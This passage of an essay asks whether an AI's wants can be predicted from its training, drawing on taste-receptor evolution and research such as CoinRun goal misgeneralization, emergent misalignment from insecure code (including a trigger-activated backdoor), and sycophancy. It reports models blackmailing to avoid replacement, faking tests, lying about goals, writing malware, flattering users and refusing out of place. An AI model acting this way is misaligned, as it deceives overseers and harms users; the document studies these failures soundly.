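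Cats are indifferent to sugar, and in 2005 Xia Li and colleagues found out why. The cat's gene for T1R2, a protein that forms part of the sweet taste receptor, is missing 247 letters of DNA, so cats can't make a working version of it. This explained an indifference people had noticed long before, but it also implies predictions. For example, cats won't be attracted by the sweetness of any substance that works through this receptor, including substances no chemist has made yet.

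Peihua Jiang and colleagues tested the same sort of inference on other carnivores in 2012. They sequenced the gene in twelve species and found it broken in seven. In taste tests, spectacled bears, which have a working gene, preferred sweet solutions, while Asian otters, which have a broken one, didn't. So the state of one gene can help predict an animal's response to a whole class of options, even unfamiliar ones. But indifference is easier to predict this way than attraction, because knowing that the gene works doesn't establish which molecules will activate the receptor.

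The discovery of sucralose shows how much this reply leaves open. In 1976 Shashikant Phadnis was working with Leslie Hough at Queen Elizabeth College in London, on a project with the sugar company Tate & Lyle to find new uses for sugar. By the usual account, Hough asked him to test a chlorinated sugar, but Phadnis misheard "test" as "taste" and tasted it. Chemists also discovered saccharin, cyclamate and aspartame by accident, when traces of their work got into their mouths. All these chemists could use a human tongue for experiments, but they still needed luck because they didn't know which of countless powders to taste.

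In 2025, researchers at Columbia University and elsewhere published detailed structures of the human sweet receptor. One shows sucralose in the binding pocket, in the T1R2 half of the receptor. Would a chemist who had a detailed structure of the receptor in 1975 have predicted sucralose?

The search isn't hopeless if the chemist already has chlorine in mind. A molecule of table sugar has eight hydroxyl groups, each an oxygen atom with a hydrogen attached, and sucralose has chlorine in place of three of them. If we ignore the orientation of the bonds, there are

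2⁸ − 1 = 255

ways to replace at least one of the eight, and 56 ways to replace exactly three. A computer could try to fit every one of these into the pocket. Without the hint about chlorine, the numbers grow quickly. With ten possible groups at each of the eight positions there are 10⁸ molecules, or a hundred million, and this still leaves out everything that isn't built on a sugar.

A molecule can also fit the pocket without tasting sweet, because binding to a receptor doesn't always switch it on, and some substances even block sweet taste. So the structure would probably have given the chemist a list of promising candidates, perhaps including sucralose, but someone would still have had to taste them. The structure with sucralose in place also shows the shape the pocket takes around sucralose, which a chemist in 1975 would have had to work out for a molecule nobody had made.

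Even a complete account of the tongue would not fully explain what an animal wants. Mice without working sweet receptors can still learn to prefer sugar, because sensors in the gut respond to it after the mice swallow. These mice put some weight on something closer to calories, like the animal in the earlier example that wants a mixture of calories and sweetness. A forecaster who considered only the sweet receptor would have overestimated how content a mouse would be with sucralose. Somebody who finds one component of an AI model that seems to correspond to a want could similarly mistake it for the whole want.

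Diligence helps, but the successful forecasts needed different amounts of information. Knowing what selection rewarded was enough to predict a taste for "sweet and fatty" food. Predicting cream and plant sugar also requires knowledge of farming, and so far only people who had already eaten ice cream have made that prediction. Phelps and Ryan predicted frogs' responses to particular sounds well, but they needed a good reconstruction of the frog's history and a list of sounds to try. The broken gene in cats and otters supports a forecast about sweeteners in general without such a list, but the forecast is only that the animals will be indifferent to them. None of these methods identified a new thing that people or animals would want before somebody had made it, and a chemist discovered that sucralose was sweet only after mishearing an instruction.

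## The reply that AI training is easier to predict than evolution

Some critics think we could learn almost nothing about gradient descent from evolution, even if nobody could have predicted our taste for ice cream from what natural selection rewarded. Developers choose an AI's data and rewards and can correct its mistakes as it learns, while evolution could do none of this for a human brain.

### Learning within a lifetime

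In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the alignment researcher Quintin Pope objects to treating the ancestral environment as humanity's training and the modern world as its deployment. (The "sharp left turn" is the idea that an AI's abilities could suddenly extend to many new areas while the methods that kept it well behaved stop working.) Nobody alive today grew up in the ancestral environment. Evolution produced genes that build a brain capable of learning, and each person's brain then learned from that person's own surroundings.

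Running a learning method L on data from environment A produces a system, L(A). Testing how an AI behaves off-distribution means comparing what L(A) does in A with what it does in a new environment B. But ancestral people were L(A) and modern people are L(B), so comparing them compares two systems with different training. We would expect them to differ, just as someone raised in Brazil and someone raised in Japan speak different languages, but that tells us little about how either would behave after moving abroad.

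On this view, the taste for ice cream is easier to explain. A child tastes some, the sugar and fat set off reward circuits in the brain, and the child becomes more inclined to look for ice cream, as ordinarily happens with reward. Evolution shaped those circuits but could not correct them as the child learned to like the wrong food. To show roughly how little supervision evolution provided, Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Selection then slightly changes the mix of genes, and the next generation starts learning from scratch, apart from what culture passes on. He compares learning about AI from this process to learning about car safety from a company that used landmines as hubcaps, since other carmakers can avoid its explosions by not using landmines.

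People who side with Yudkowsky raised the charge of hindsight here too. Reinforcement learning can describe why anyone likes anything, once we know that they like it. Someone who watches the child enjoy a first spoonful can easily predict that the child will want another, because they have seen the reward being given. The aliens had to say beforehand which foods would set off the circuits.

An AI developer can see that too, which is a real advantage over the aliens. The lesson would be to avoid rewarding bad actions, but that only covers actions that come up in training. If an AI never has a chance to tamper with the record of its ratings, training never rewards or penalises tampering, and what the AI does when the chance comes depends on how it generalises from the rest of its training. Ice cream is a poor example of this problem, because people are rewarded when they eat it. Pope's argument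 is a reason to drop the example, but it doesn't show that the problem is rare.

Some AI training also has two levels, as evolution did. Developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict people's ratings, and then use its scores to train the AI. They may not know exactly what the reward model responds to, much as evolution produced a sweet receptor that responds to sucralose, which didn't exist when the receptor evolved. Developers can at least inspect the scores and replace the reward model partway through training.

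Developers would have less control over an AI that kept learning after its release from situations nobody had selected. They could instead keep the released model fixed, record the unexpected situations it encounters, and retrain it later under supervision. Pope himself thinks it is riskier for AIs to keep refining their own training data, because the longer-term effects are harder to predict.

### A culture that forbids interest

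In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related argument about how finely evolution and AI training can each control what they produce. All three co-founded the AI company Mechanize. They also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no evidence could refute.

Selection works only through the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. Barnett and colleagues compare evolution to training an algorithm that then trains a neural network. Someone who knew only the goal of the outer training might well fail to predict the network's quirks. They think a network that developers train directly should be much easier to predict, if one knows the objective and the data. They consider gradient descent closer to the way a brain learns than to evolution, so they use upbringing as their example. If you raise a person in a culture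 where everyone regards lending money at interest as immoral, you can predict with high reliability that this person will too.

That seems right, and it counts against any claim that training never instils what the teachers intend. But the forecast leaves open what people will do when they get a new option. Suppose three people grow up in such a village. Anna objects to profiting from a neighbour's need, Boris objects to breaking the village's rules, and Clara is afraid of disgrace. All three condemn lending at interest and never do it. Then a trader shows them a new kind of contract. You buy your neighbour's cow for 100 coins today, and the neighbour promises to buy it back for 110 in a year. The money changes hands as it would in a loan at 10% interest, but nobody has called it a loan. Anna refuses. Boris signs unless the elders have ruled against it, and Clara signs if she can keep it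 secret.

The forecast was correct about all three villagers, but we still can't use it to predict who will sign the contract. Their upbringing is compatible with several different wants, and the contract is a new option for which those wants lead to different choices. A teacher who anticipated such contracts could have discussed them with the children, just as a developer can add cases to the training data, but it is hard to think of the contract before the trader does.

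We are confident in the example partly because people have watched a great many children grow up and seen that they usually absorb the moral views around them. Someone who had read all the village's books but had never met a child would have less reason to be sure. AI developers have experience of earlier models, which helps, but none of those models had the power or the options that people are most worried about.

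Upbringing also has to work with what the child already likes. A village that taught its children to find honey disgusting would probably have less success than one that taught them to disapprove of charging interest. This is a point in favour of Barnett and colleagues, since an AI has no inherited appetites and its developers choose the rewards. But post-training starts with a network that pre-training has already shaped. If Soares is right about invented court cases, a habit from pre-training can survive later attempts to remove it.

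Comparing AI training to upbringing doesn't make an AI's wants easy to predict in detail, either. Parents can usually predict what language their child will speak and roughly what the child will think about theft, but they are often surprised by what the child wants to do for a living. People also don't simply want whatever their brains learn to do well. The brain constantly learns to predict what the eyes will see next, yet hardly anyone sits in a dark room to make the prediction easier. Pope claims only that learning within a lifetime is more informative about AI than evolution is, which he considers a very low bar.

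### Developers as breeders

Another analogy compares AI developers to animal breeders. A dog breeder decides where the dogs live, looks at each litter, and chooses which dogs will have puppies, whereas nobody supervised natural selection. Developers likewise pick the data and tasks, test the model during training, and change the training if they dislike what they find.

Dog breeding gives this reply some support, because breeders got roughly what they selected for. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower resting levels of cortisol, a stress hormone. Seeing human faces also triggers a strong release of oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and the exceptions are mostly breeds whose breeders wanted aggression. Gradient descent should be more precise than breeding, because it doesn't have to wait for a useful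 variation to appear.

However, breeders can select only for traits they can observe. Generations of breeders could reward dogs for protecting children without learning what those dogs would do if they could build walls. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a similar case with an AI in *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled players of the building game Minecraft into a small box to "protect" them from threats. The model may have had an odd idea of protection, or it may just have been bad at the game.

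Even people who like the dog-breeding analogy admit that a superintelligent dog might not be good for us, because it might prefer to replace humans with ideal owners who would play with it all day. But they argue that breeders of ever-cleverer dogs would have many generations to notice this preference and breed against it. That would depend on whether the preference shows in dogs that aren't yet clever enough to act on it.

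### More room for exceptions

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that gradient descent has finer control than natural selection but draw the opposite conclusion. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that the small size of the genome partly explains why some people are really honest. Our ancestors needed to look honest and friendly long before they could work out when lying was safe. A few genes couldn't encode a complete guide to lying. They could more easily produce a person who actually cared about honesty and therefore looked honest.

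A large network doesn't have to economise like this, because it has room for huge numbers of conversational patterns, including separate ones for when honesty is useful and when it isn't. It can also learn to predict what friendly people say without becoming friendly, just as a person can predict what a drunk person will say without getting drunk.

An invented example shows how this affects forecasting. Suppose there are 30 kinds of situation in which a system can either lie or tell the truth, and training covers 20 of them and rewards the truth every time. A system that has learned one rule, "tell the truth", will do so in the other ten as well. A system that stores a separate answer for each situation might do anything in those ten, which leaves

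2¹⁰ = 1,024

possible patterns of behaviour, only one of which is honest throughout. A system with too little memory for 30 separate answers has to use something like the rule. A system with plenty of memory could do either.

A network with room for exceptions won't necessarily learn them, because inductive bias also matters. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that gradient descent has some bias towards simple solutions, but they think natural selection's bias is much stronger. Some of their critics think gradient descent's bias is very strong too. Developers can also narrow the possibilities by adding data. Training on five of the ten missing situations reduces the 1,024 possible patterns to 32, even for a system that stores every answer separately.

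Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each of which performs about four operations in sequence, so the model takes at most about 500 steps in a row to produce each token. Yudkowsky and Soares offer what they call a wild guess that it makes up for this limited depth by storing an enormous collection of fairly shallow patterns that overlap and interact. Their guess concerns models from 2024, and they acknowledge that the models of 2025 were harder to call shallow. A model that reasons at length before answering can take many more steps by building on the text it has already written.

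Honesty is a convenient example for this argument because the simple solution was also the good one. The sweet tooth was a simple solution too, but it led people to sucralose. A narrow genome may therefore make wants simpler, and perhaps easier to predict, without bringing them closer to what selection rewarded.

### Are the failures alien or human?

Failures of existing AI models might show which side is right, but the two sides interpret them differently. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases that they think are just what one would expect if models had alien drives that mostly but not entirely coincide with being helpful. During tests, an early version of Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, faked legal documents and tried to write self-propagating malware. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on hard programming tasks by faking tests, and one user reported that it apologised when caught, then cheated again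 where it was harder to spot. An update made ChatGPT flatter and agree with users far too much. xAI's Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The list also includes chatbots that encouraged users' delusions.

In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* tests, models worked for fictional companies that gave them harmless business goals. In at least some cases, models from every developer in the study resorted to harmful acts such as blackmail or leaking secrets when nothing else would prevent their replacement or achieve their goals. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests, but newer simulations found other failures, including secret sabotage of code (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026).

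Barnett and colleagues reply that every item on the list is distinctly human. People blackmail, cheat, flatter and encourage one another's delusions, and Hitler was a real person. They add that these behaviours are rare in ordinary use, as they are among people. They think the list is better evidence that AIs have human drives than that they have alien ones.

The human reading has a plausible cause. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* that pre-training on a vast amount of human writing probably gives models many human-like ways of representing the world. A model has to understand early on what people mean by "honesty" or "helpfulness".

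But we would expect a system that has learned to imitate people to fail in ways that look human, whatever drives it. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a model's personas to masks and argue that what matters is the machinery that chooses between them. An AI that plays a blackmailer because its situation resembles a thriller would write much the same email as an AI that wants to survive, so the blackmail is weak evidence for either theory over the other.

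Mistakes that no person would make are better evidence for the alien reading. Yudkowsky and Soares describe models that lapse into strange gibberish when they talk to one another, and bad prose by GPT-5 that other models praise as delightful. They also cite jailbreaks, the sometimes bizarre prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. Barnett and colleagues answer that people find jailbreaks by searching for inputs that break the model, and that we have no reason to expect a future AI's surroundings to do the same. This doesn't explain the gibberish or the Minecraft box, since nobody seems to have designed those situations to trick the models. But such mistakes don't necessarily show that the models want strange things.

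Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that current models have settled wants. In *Doesn’t the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, they guess that something more like a "giant context-dependent tangle of mechanisms" drives these models, and that in mid-2025 it didn't quite make sense to speak of a model's preferences. If they are right, the list is, on either reading, weak evidence about what a more coherent system would want.

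The disagreement affects whether forecasters can use what they know about people to predict what models will do. If models have human drives, a forecaster can ask what a person would do in the model's position. Someone about to lose their job might lie to keep it, and someone whose pay depends on a test might cheat. This gives a useful list of things to watch for, but the forecaster still wouldn't know which person the model will resemble. Human-like wants also aren't necessarily safe. One reader of the essay by Barnett and colleagues thought that a human who became superintelligent would also carry a high risk of disaster, probably through selfishness.

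If the drives are alien, the same method may work while the model is in familiar situations and then fail without warning. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore recommend looking at what models do in strange, high-pressure situations.

A forecaster can predict some of the failures without deciding between the two readings. For example, they can predict that a model rewarded for passing tests may find ways to pass them without doing the work, and that a model rewarded for approval will flatter people. These forecasts rely on the training signal and Pope's rule that rewarding an action in one situation makes similar actions more likely in similar situations. They are too coarse for a developer to predict whether a model that fakes a test would also falsify the records of a company it was running.

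### Close to the target or easy to predict

The question is whether anyone can predict what a trained system will want, but both sides sometimes argue about whether it will want what its developers intended. Wants can get closer to the intended ones and still become harder to predict. Suppose that the target for the animal that puts weight *a* on calories and the rest on sweetness is a pure want for calories, so *a* should be 1. If evolution produced *a* = 0.1 every time, it would miss the target badly, but anyone who had seen one run could predict that the next animal would rank sucralose above honey. If *a* were instead equally likely to land anywhere between 0.5 and 1, every animal would be closer to the target, but half would rank sucralose last and half would rank it above strawberries.

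We can sort the differences between gradient descent and natural selection in the same way.

| Difference | Effect on how closely wants match the target | Effect on how predictable they are |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent sets every parameter directly | Behaviour fits the training cases more closely | Helps in similar cases; elsewhere depends on inductive bias |
| Developers choose the data and rewards | They can reward what they intend | Helps, because the forecaster can know the training history |
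| Developers inspect and correct the model | Removes faults that show | Helps, but only with options that somebody has tested |
| The model has a concept of what developers intend | Makes it possible to want the target itself | Little, unless one can tell whether that concept drives the model |
| Developers can repeat a training run | None directly | Helps if similar runs produce similar wants |

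A model's understanding of human values mainly affects how closely its goals could match what its developers intended. Our ancestors couldn't have wanted genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it, whereas a language model can describe in detail what its developers hope for. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody knows how to make an AI reliably pursue one particular concept it has. Even if they are wrong and models sometimes do come to pursue the intended concept, a forecaster still has to find out whether a particular model does.

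Being able to repeat training affects prediction more directly. Phelps and Ryan had to reconstruct the túngara frog's history before they could forecast its responses, and nobody can rerun human evolution. A developer can keep the whole training history and train small models before a large one. Pope quotes OpenAI's report that it reliably predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Those predictions were about how well the model would do its tasks. To predict wants this way, a developer would also need to know whether a small model's wants carry over to a larger one that has options the small one never had.

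## What trained models have done in situations unlike their training

Repeating a training run helps a forecaster only if the runs turn out alike. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested whether they do in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, training the language model BERT 100 times on the same task with the same data. Every run started from the same pre-trained network and differed only in its *random seed*, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run. Here, those were the starting weights of a small final layer and the order of the examples.

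### A hundred runs of the same training

One study tested 100 BERT models on deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. On new examples of the same kind as their training data, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two of them gave the same answer 93% of the time on average. The study also used sentence pairs that a model would get wrong if it only checked for shared words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but such a model would answer that it does. On swapped pairs like this one, where guessing would score 50%, the best model got 66% right and the worst got none right.

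The training data didn't determine whether a model would follow the grammar or match the words, because both approaches scored about the same. McCoy and colleagues think BERT's inductive bias was probably too weak to favour one solution. Although the models varied, they behaved fairly consistently on five of the test's six main categories.

The test's creators had foreseen the shortcut, since they built the test around three shortcuts that they thought such models would probably learn. When McCoy and colleagues started, it was an open question whether the runs would agree, although experiments on artificial tasks had suggested that they might not. In one of these, 50 networks all scored above 99% on the training task, but their scores on a new task ranged from close to 0% to over 90%. A forecaster who knew this work could have predicted a wide spread for BERT too, but not the score of any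 particular run.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) later reported that the grammar-following models and the word-matching models are separate solutions. The two groups lie in different valleys of the loss landscape, where each point is a possible set of weights and its height is the loss.

BERT is tiny by today's standards, but evidence from ordinary tests suggests that size alone doesn't make training runs alike. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) compares 1,000 runs of BERT's standard version with 1,000 runs of its large version on a task of recognising paraphrases. The error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points for the standard version and 2.24 points for the large one. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), accuracy on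 one standard language task had a standard deviation of about 4 points across five random seeds. These tests resembled the training, so the results don't show how much larger models vary in situations unlike their training.

In a more recent paper, *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models over many cycles and found some cases in which a trait such as hopelessness or sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) grew much stronger. When they repeated these cases from the same starting model with new random seeds, the trait grew again in 25.3% of runs. When they also retrained the starting model, it grew in only 0.6%. Some decline is normal when researchers select striking cases and repeat them, but that doesn't explain the large difference between the two rates. The growth seems to have depended mostly on the particular copy of the starting model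 rather than on the procedure used to train it.

### The coin at the end of the level

BERT labeled sentences, so it is a stretch to say that it wanted anything. An agent that plays a game is a better example. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

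The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In every training level, going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin, just as ranking the natural foods by sweetness gave the same order as ranking them by calories.

An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it by accident, so a trained agent's success rate needs to be compared with a baseline. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have had this small advantage only because it was better at staying alive.

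Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour across several seeds in this case, so the training history and the inductive bias, rather than the seed, seem to have settled the outcome. A forecaster still had to know which behaviour the bias favoured. In another of their experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward did not favour colour over shape, and it is hard to see how anyone could have predicted this result without first trying it or a similar case.

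Other researchers had suggested some of these tests in advance. Hubinger proposed a maze with cheese always in one corner (2020), and Barnett proposed a game of keys and chests (2019). In Barnett's game, an agent gets a reward only for opening chests, and during training there are twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected every key before it opened the remaining chests, though the extra keys were useless. Hubinger and Barnett had spotted proxies that an agent might learn, and the agents did learn them. But the two researchers were also designing the new situations, so they didn't have to guess what those would be.

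The problem was easy to fix. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was also enough to teach the agent to find coins anywhere. This supports the view that developers can train away a bad proxy, at least if they think to vary the relevant feature during training.

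### Insecure code

Langosco and colleagues were looking for a particular kind of mistake, but Jan Betley and his colleagues found theirs by accident while studying models' self-knowledge, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the model behind most versions of ChatGPT, on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw.

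The model then wrote insecure code, as expected, but when the researchers asked it ordinary questions, it also sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, whereas the original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task.

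The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes two control experiments that helped isolate the cause. In one, the researchers kept the requests but replaced the answers with secure code, and the misalignment didn't appear. In the other, they kept the insecure answers but had the users ask for insecure code for educational purposes, and again the model showed no misalignment. The same code therefore had different effects depending on why the user seemed to want it, and a forecaster who looked only at the answers would have missed this.

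The amount of data and the choice of model also mattered. Training on 500 different examples had little effect. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fewer bad answers than GPT-4o, and the smaller GPT-4o mini gave none unless the researchers asked it for code. In another variant, the model wrote insecure code only when the user's text contained a certain trigger, and it was misaligned only when the trigger was present, so someone who tested it without knowing the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

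Before publishing, the researchers asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be, and the respondents rated the actual results "highly surprising". This is better evidence that the results were unexpected than asking people afterwards would be. But a surprise rating isn't a probability, and the respondents might have expected some milder spread of bad behaviour.

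It is also unclear how much we can learn from the experiment about what the model wanted. Even on the selected questions, four answers in five were not clearly misaligned, and Owain Evans, one of the researchers, said the models are "not coherent". If a model recommends poison in one conversation and gives sensible advice in the next, its character is unstable, but it isn't necessarily pursuing a goal.

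Once researchers knew about the effect, they could predict more cases of it. A team at Imperial College London got misaligned answers 40% of the time after training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to give wrong advice about car maintenance, then asked it for ways to make money quickly, and its first suggestion was to rob a bank. OpenAI thinks this happens because such training strengthens a "misaligned persona" that the model picked up in pre-training.

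These cases suggest a rough forecast that a model trained to give quietly harmful answers on one topic may become harmful on others. But a developer who removed all the harmful advice from a dataset could still get a misaligned model. *Position* (2026) describes models that learned unusual aesthetic preferences or scatological ones from data with no harmful advice. Of their coherent answers to the standard questions, 5.9% and 4.5% respectively were misaligned, close to the 4.0% that another team had reported for malicious code.

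The training run itself seems to matter less here than it did for BERT. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset to find a model that learned the task equally well without becoming broadly misaligned. They didn't find a strong example.

### Old birds and conscious chatbots

Some narrow training has strange effects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to use out-of-date names for birds. It then behaved as though it were living in the nineteenth century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. They also trained a model on 90 personal facts that matched Hitler's biography, each harmless by itself, such as a fondness for Wagner. The model took on the rest of Hitler's character.

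Both results make sense in hindsight. Most texts that use nineteenth-century bird names date from the nineteenth century, so a widely read model might well associate the names with the period. But the training data fit two predictions equally well, that the model would write like someone from that period or that it would use the old bird names and otherwise stay the same. A person told to use the old names would change only the names, and many forecasters would probably have expected the model to do so too.

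A 2026 successor, *Consciousness Cluster*, reports that training GPT-4.1 to claim that it is conscious changed its stated preferences on subjects the training hadn't covered. Other models' preferences moved in the same directions but less strongly. Instructing an ordinary GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious produced a much stronger form of the shift. An easy way to forecast the effects of training a trait into a model is therefore to first ask the model to act as if it had the trait and see what else changes.

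Commercial models also carry learned habits, such as refusing requests, into settings where they don't belong. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports an automated search for such cases. For refusals, all the outputs that the search collected from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 broke the researchers' rules, compared with 13% for Gemini 3 and 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. The search was designed to find failures, so these are not rates in normal use. Still, the gap between two Claude models of the same generation suggests that knowing who trained a model, and roughly how, isn't enough to predict such habits.

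### The update that flattered everyone

OpenAI had a chance to predict a commercial product's behaviour when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT in April 2025. The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, it was clear that the model was far too eager to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to restore the previous version on Monday.

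OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before it released an update to GPT-4o. The new version generally did well on standard tests of its behaviour, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company went ahead because of the good results from users. It also wrongly expected the update to be "fairly subtle".

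OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later it added that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and wrote that the changes "may have played a part".

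It would have been fairly easy to predict that a model rewarded for approval would flatter users to some degree. It was harder to predict how much flattery this particular mixture of rewards would produce, and the tests that OpenAI relied on were badly suited to predicting this. Users may like both a helpful model and one that flatters them, so whether they like a model doesn't show which kind it is. The testers' vague unease turned out to be better evidence, but nobody could have predicted from it what the model would say to an angry user.

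### Training that carries over well

Most of what a model learns in post-training carries over as developers hope. Instruction-following is the best example. *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models* (2024) reports that a model fine-tuned only on English instructions can give helpful answers to complex requests in other languages, if the training uses enough data and settings chosen with those languages in mind. The main weakness was more factual errors in the non-English answers. *Deep Exploration of Cross-Lingual Zero-Shot Generalization in Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that training across languages also improved performance on unfamiliar tasks in both English and Korean.

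*Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality* (2024) found that replacing only 40 English examples with examples in other languages significantly improved how well a model followed instructions in those languages. It also found that the skill transferred between languages better than people had previously known, so forecasters can be too pessimistic as well.

The online essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* cites models' behavior outside their training as evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares. It argues that a pre-trained model already has the concept of following instructions, so a little training is enough to make the model follow them, and that models trained on narrow sets of English questions also follow programming instructions. The essay concludes that early human-level systems might plausibly keep following instructions even with far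 more power than they had in training. A reader objected that Claude still cheats on programming tasks that would take a person an hour.

The evidence about languages is solid, but it concerns new situations, not new options. A request for a summary calls for the same kind of action in Korean as in English. The model would have a new option if it could edit the record of its own ratings, because it could then earn approval without writing the summary. Without such an option, a model that wants approval would perform as well in Korean as one that wants to follow instructions.

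Training on good traits can also generalize. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) mentions work in which training on specific positive traits made models behave better across a variety of tests. But it also mentions models that learned to be warmer and more empathetic, then became sycophantic and made substantially more errors. The forecast that a model trained on good behaviour will behave well seems decent but rough, and nobody has fully mapped the exceptions.

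### Which results get published

Published experiments like these give a distorted idea of how often models surprise people. Researchers write papers about a model that praises Hitler after being trained to write bad code, but rarely about one that writes tidier code after being trained to do so. If 50 of 1,000 fine-tuning experiments had surprising results, and researchers published half of those but only 1% of the other 950, readers would see 25 surprising results and about 10 ordinary ones. They might conclude that models usually behave unpredictably, although only 5% of the models did.

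The published record is also biased in the other direction, because researchers can only report surprises they notice, and they usually test for things they have already thought of. Betley and his colleagues found the effects of training on insecure code only because their model rated its own alignment low, which made them curious enough to ask it about other subjects. Other models may have changed in ways nobody has looked for.

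One way to avoid the selection effect is to plan a large set of experiments and report all of them. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) did this in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* with 24 traits, including cooperation and spitefulness. They strengthened one trait at a time in three models and measured how much the others changed. The others typically changed about a quarter as much as the strengthened trait.

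The researchers then compared several ways of predicting the side effects of fine-tuning. They scored each with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order of the effects is exactly right and about 0 if it is no better than chance.

| Basis for the forecast | Correlation with the measured effects |
|---|---|
| The same training on other models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
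| Reinforcement learning for the trait, on the same model | 0.42 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts | 0.21 to 0.35 |

Claude could read the definitions of the tests but not the results. Its forecasts were better than nothing but much worse than running the training on another model. The moderate figure for reinforcement learning means that two ways of training the same trait into the same model had noticeably different side effects. Expectations based on human psychology were sometimes wrong. For example, models trained to be cooperative became less caring towards users and more willing to comply with harmful requests, the opposite of what one would expect in people.

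Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a test of over 5,000 forecasting questions. Each asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will noticeably increase a fault such as deception or sycophancy. Only about 22% of the cases in the final test went wrong, so a forecaster who always predicted no problem would have been right about 78% of the time while missing every case that went wrong. The researchers therefore also measured how often a forecaster gives a higher risk to a case that went wrong than to one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure.

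Leading AI models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when the researchers asked them for a forecast, while a purpose-built system scored 0.80. One AI model in the system reads the dataset, and another rates how consistently and how broadly the data pushes towards misbehaviour. A formula then combines these ratings with how common the fault usually is and how prone the model being trained already was to it. The researchers fitted the formula to the outcomes of earlier training runs, and it also worked on stronger models and new datasets. This is evidence that some faults can be forecast from the training history. The method is limited, however, because the researchers measured faults with multiple-choice questions and somebody had to name the 16 faults beforehand.

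Forecasts improve once the trained model is available. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice on one topic, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe advice on another, such as DIY. If *p* is the share of unsafe answers on a topic, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve, then the results fell close to a straight line:

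Φ⁻¹(*p* on the new topic) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(*p* on the trained topic).

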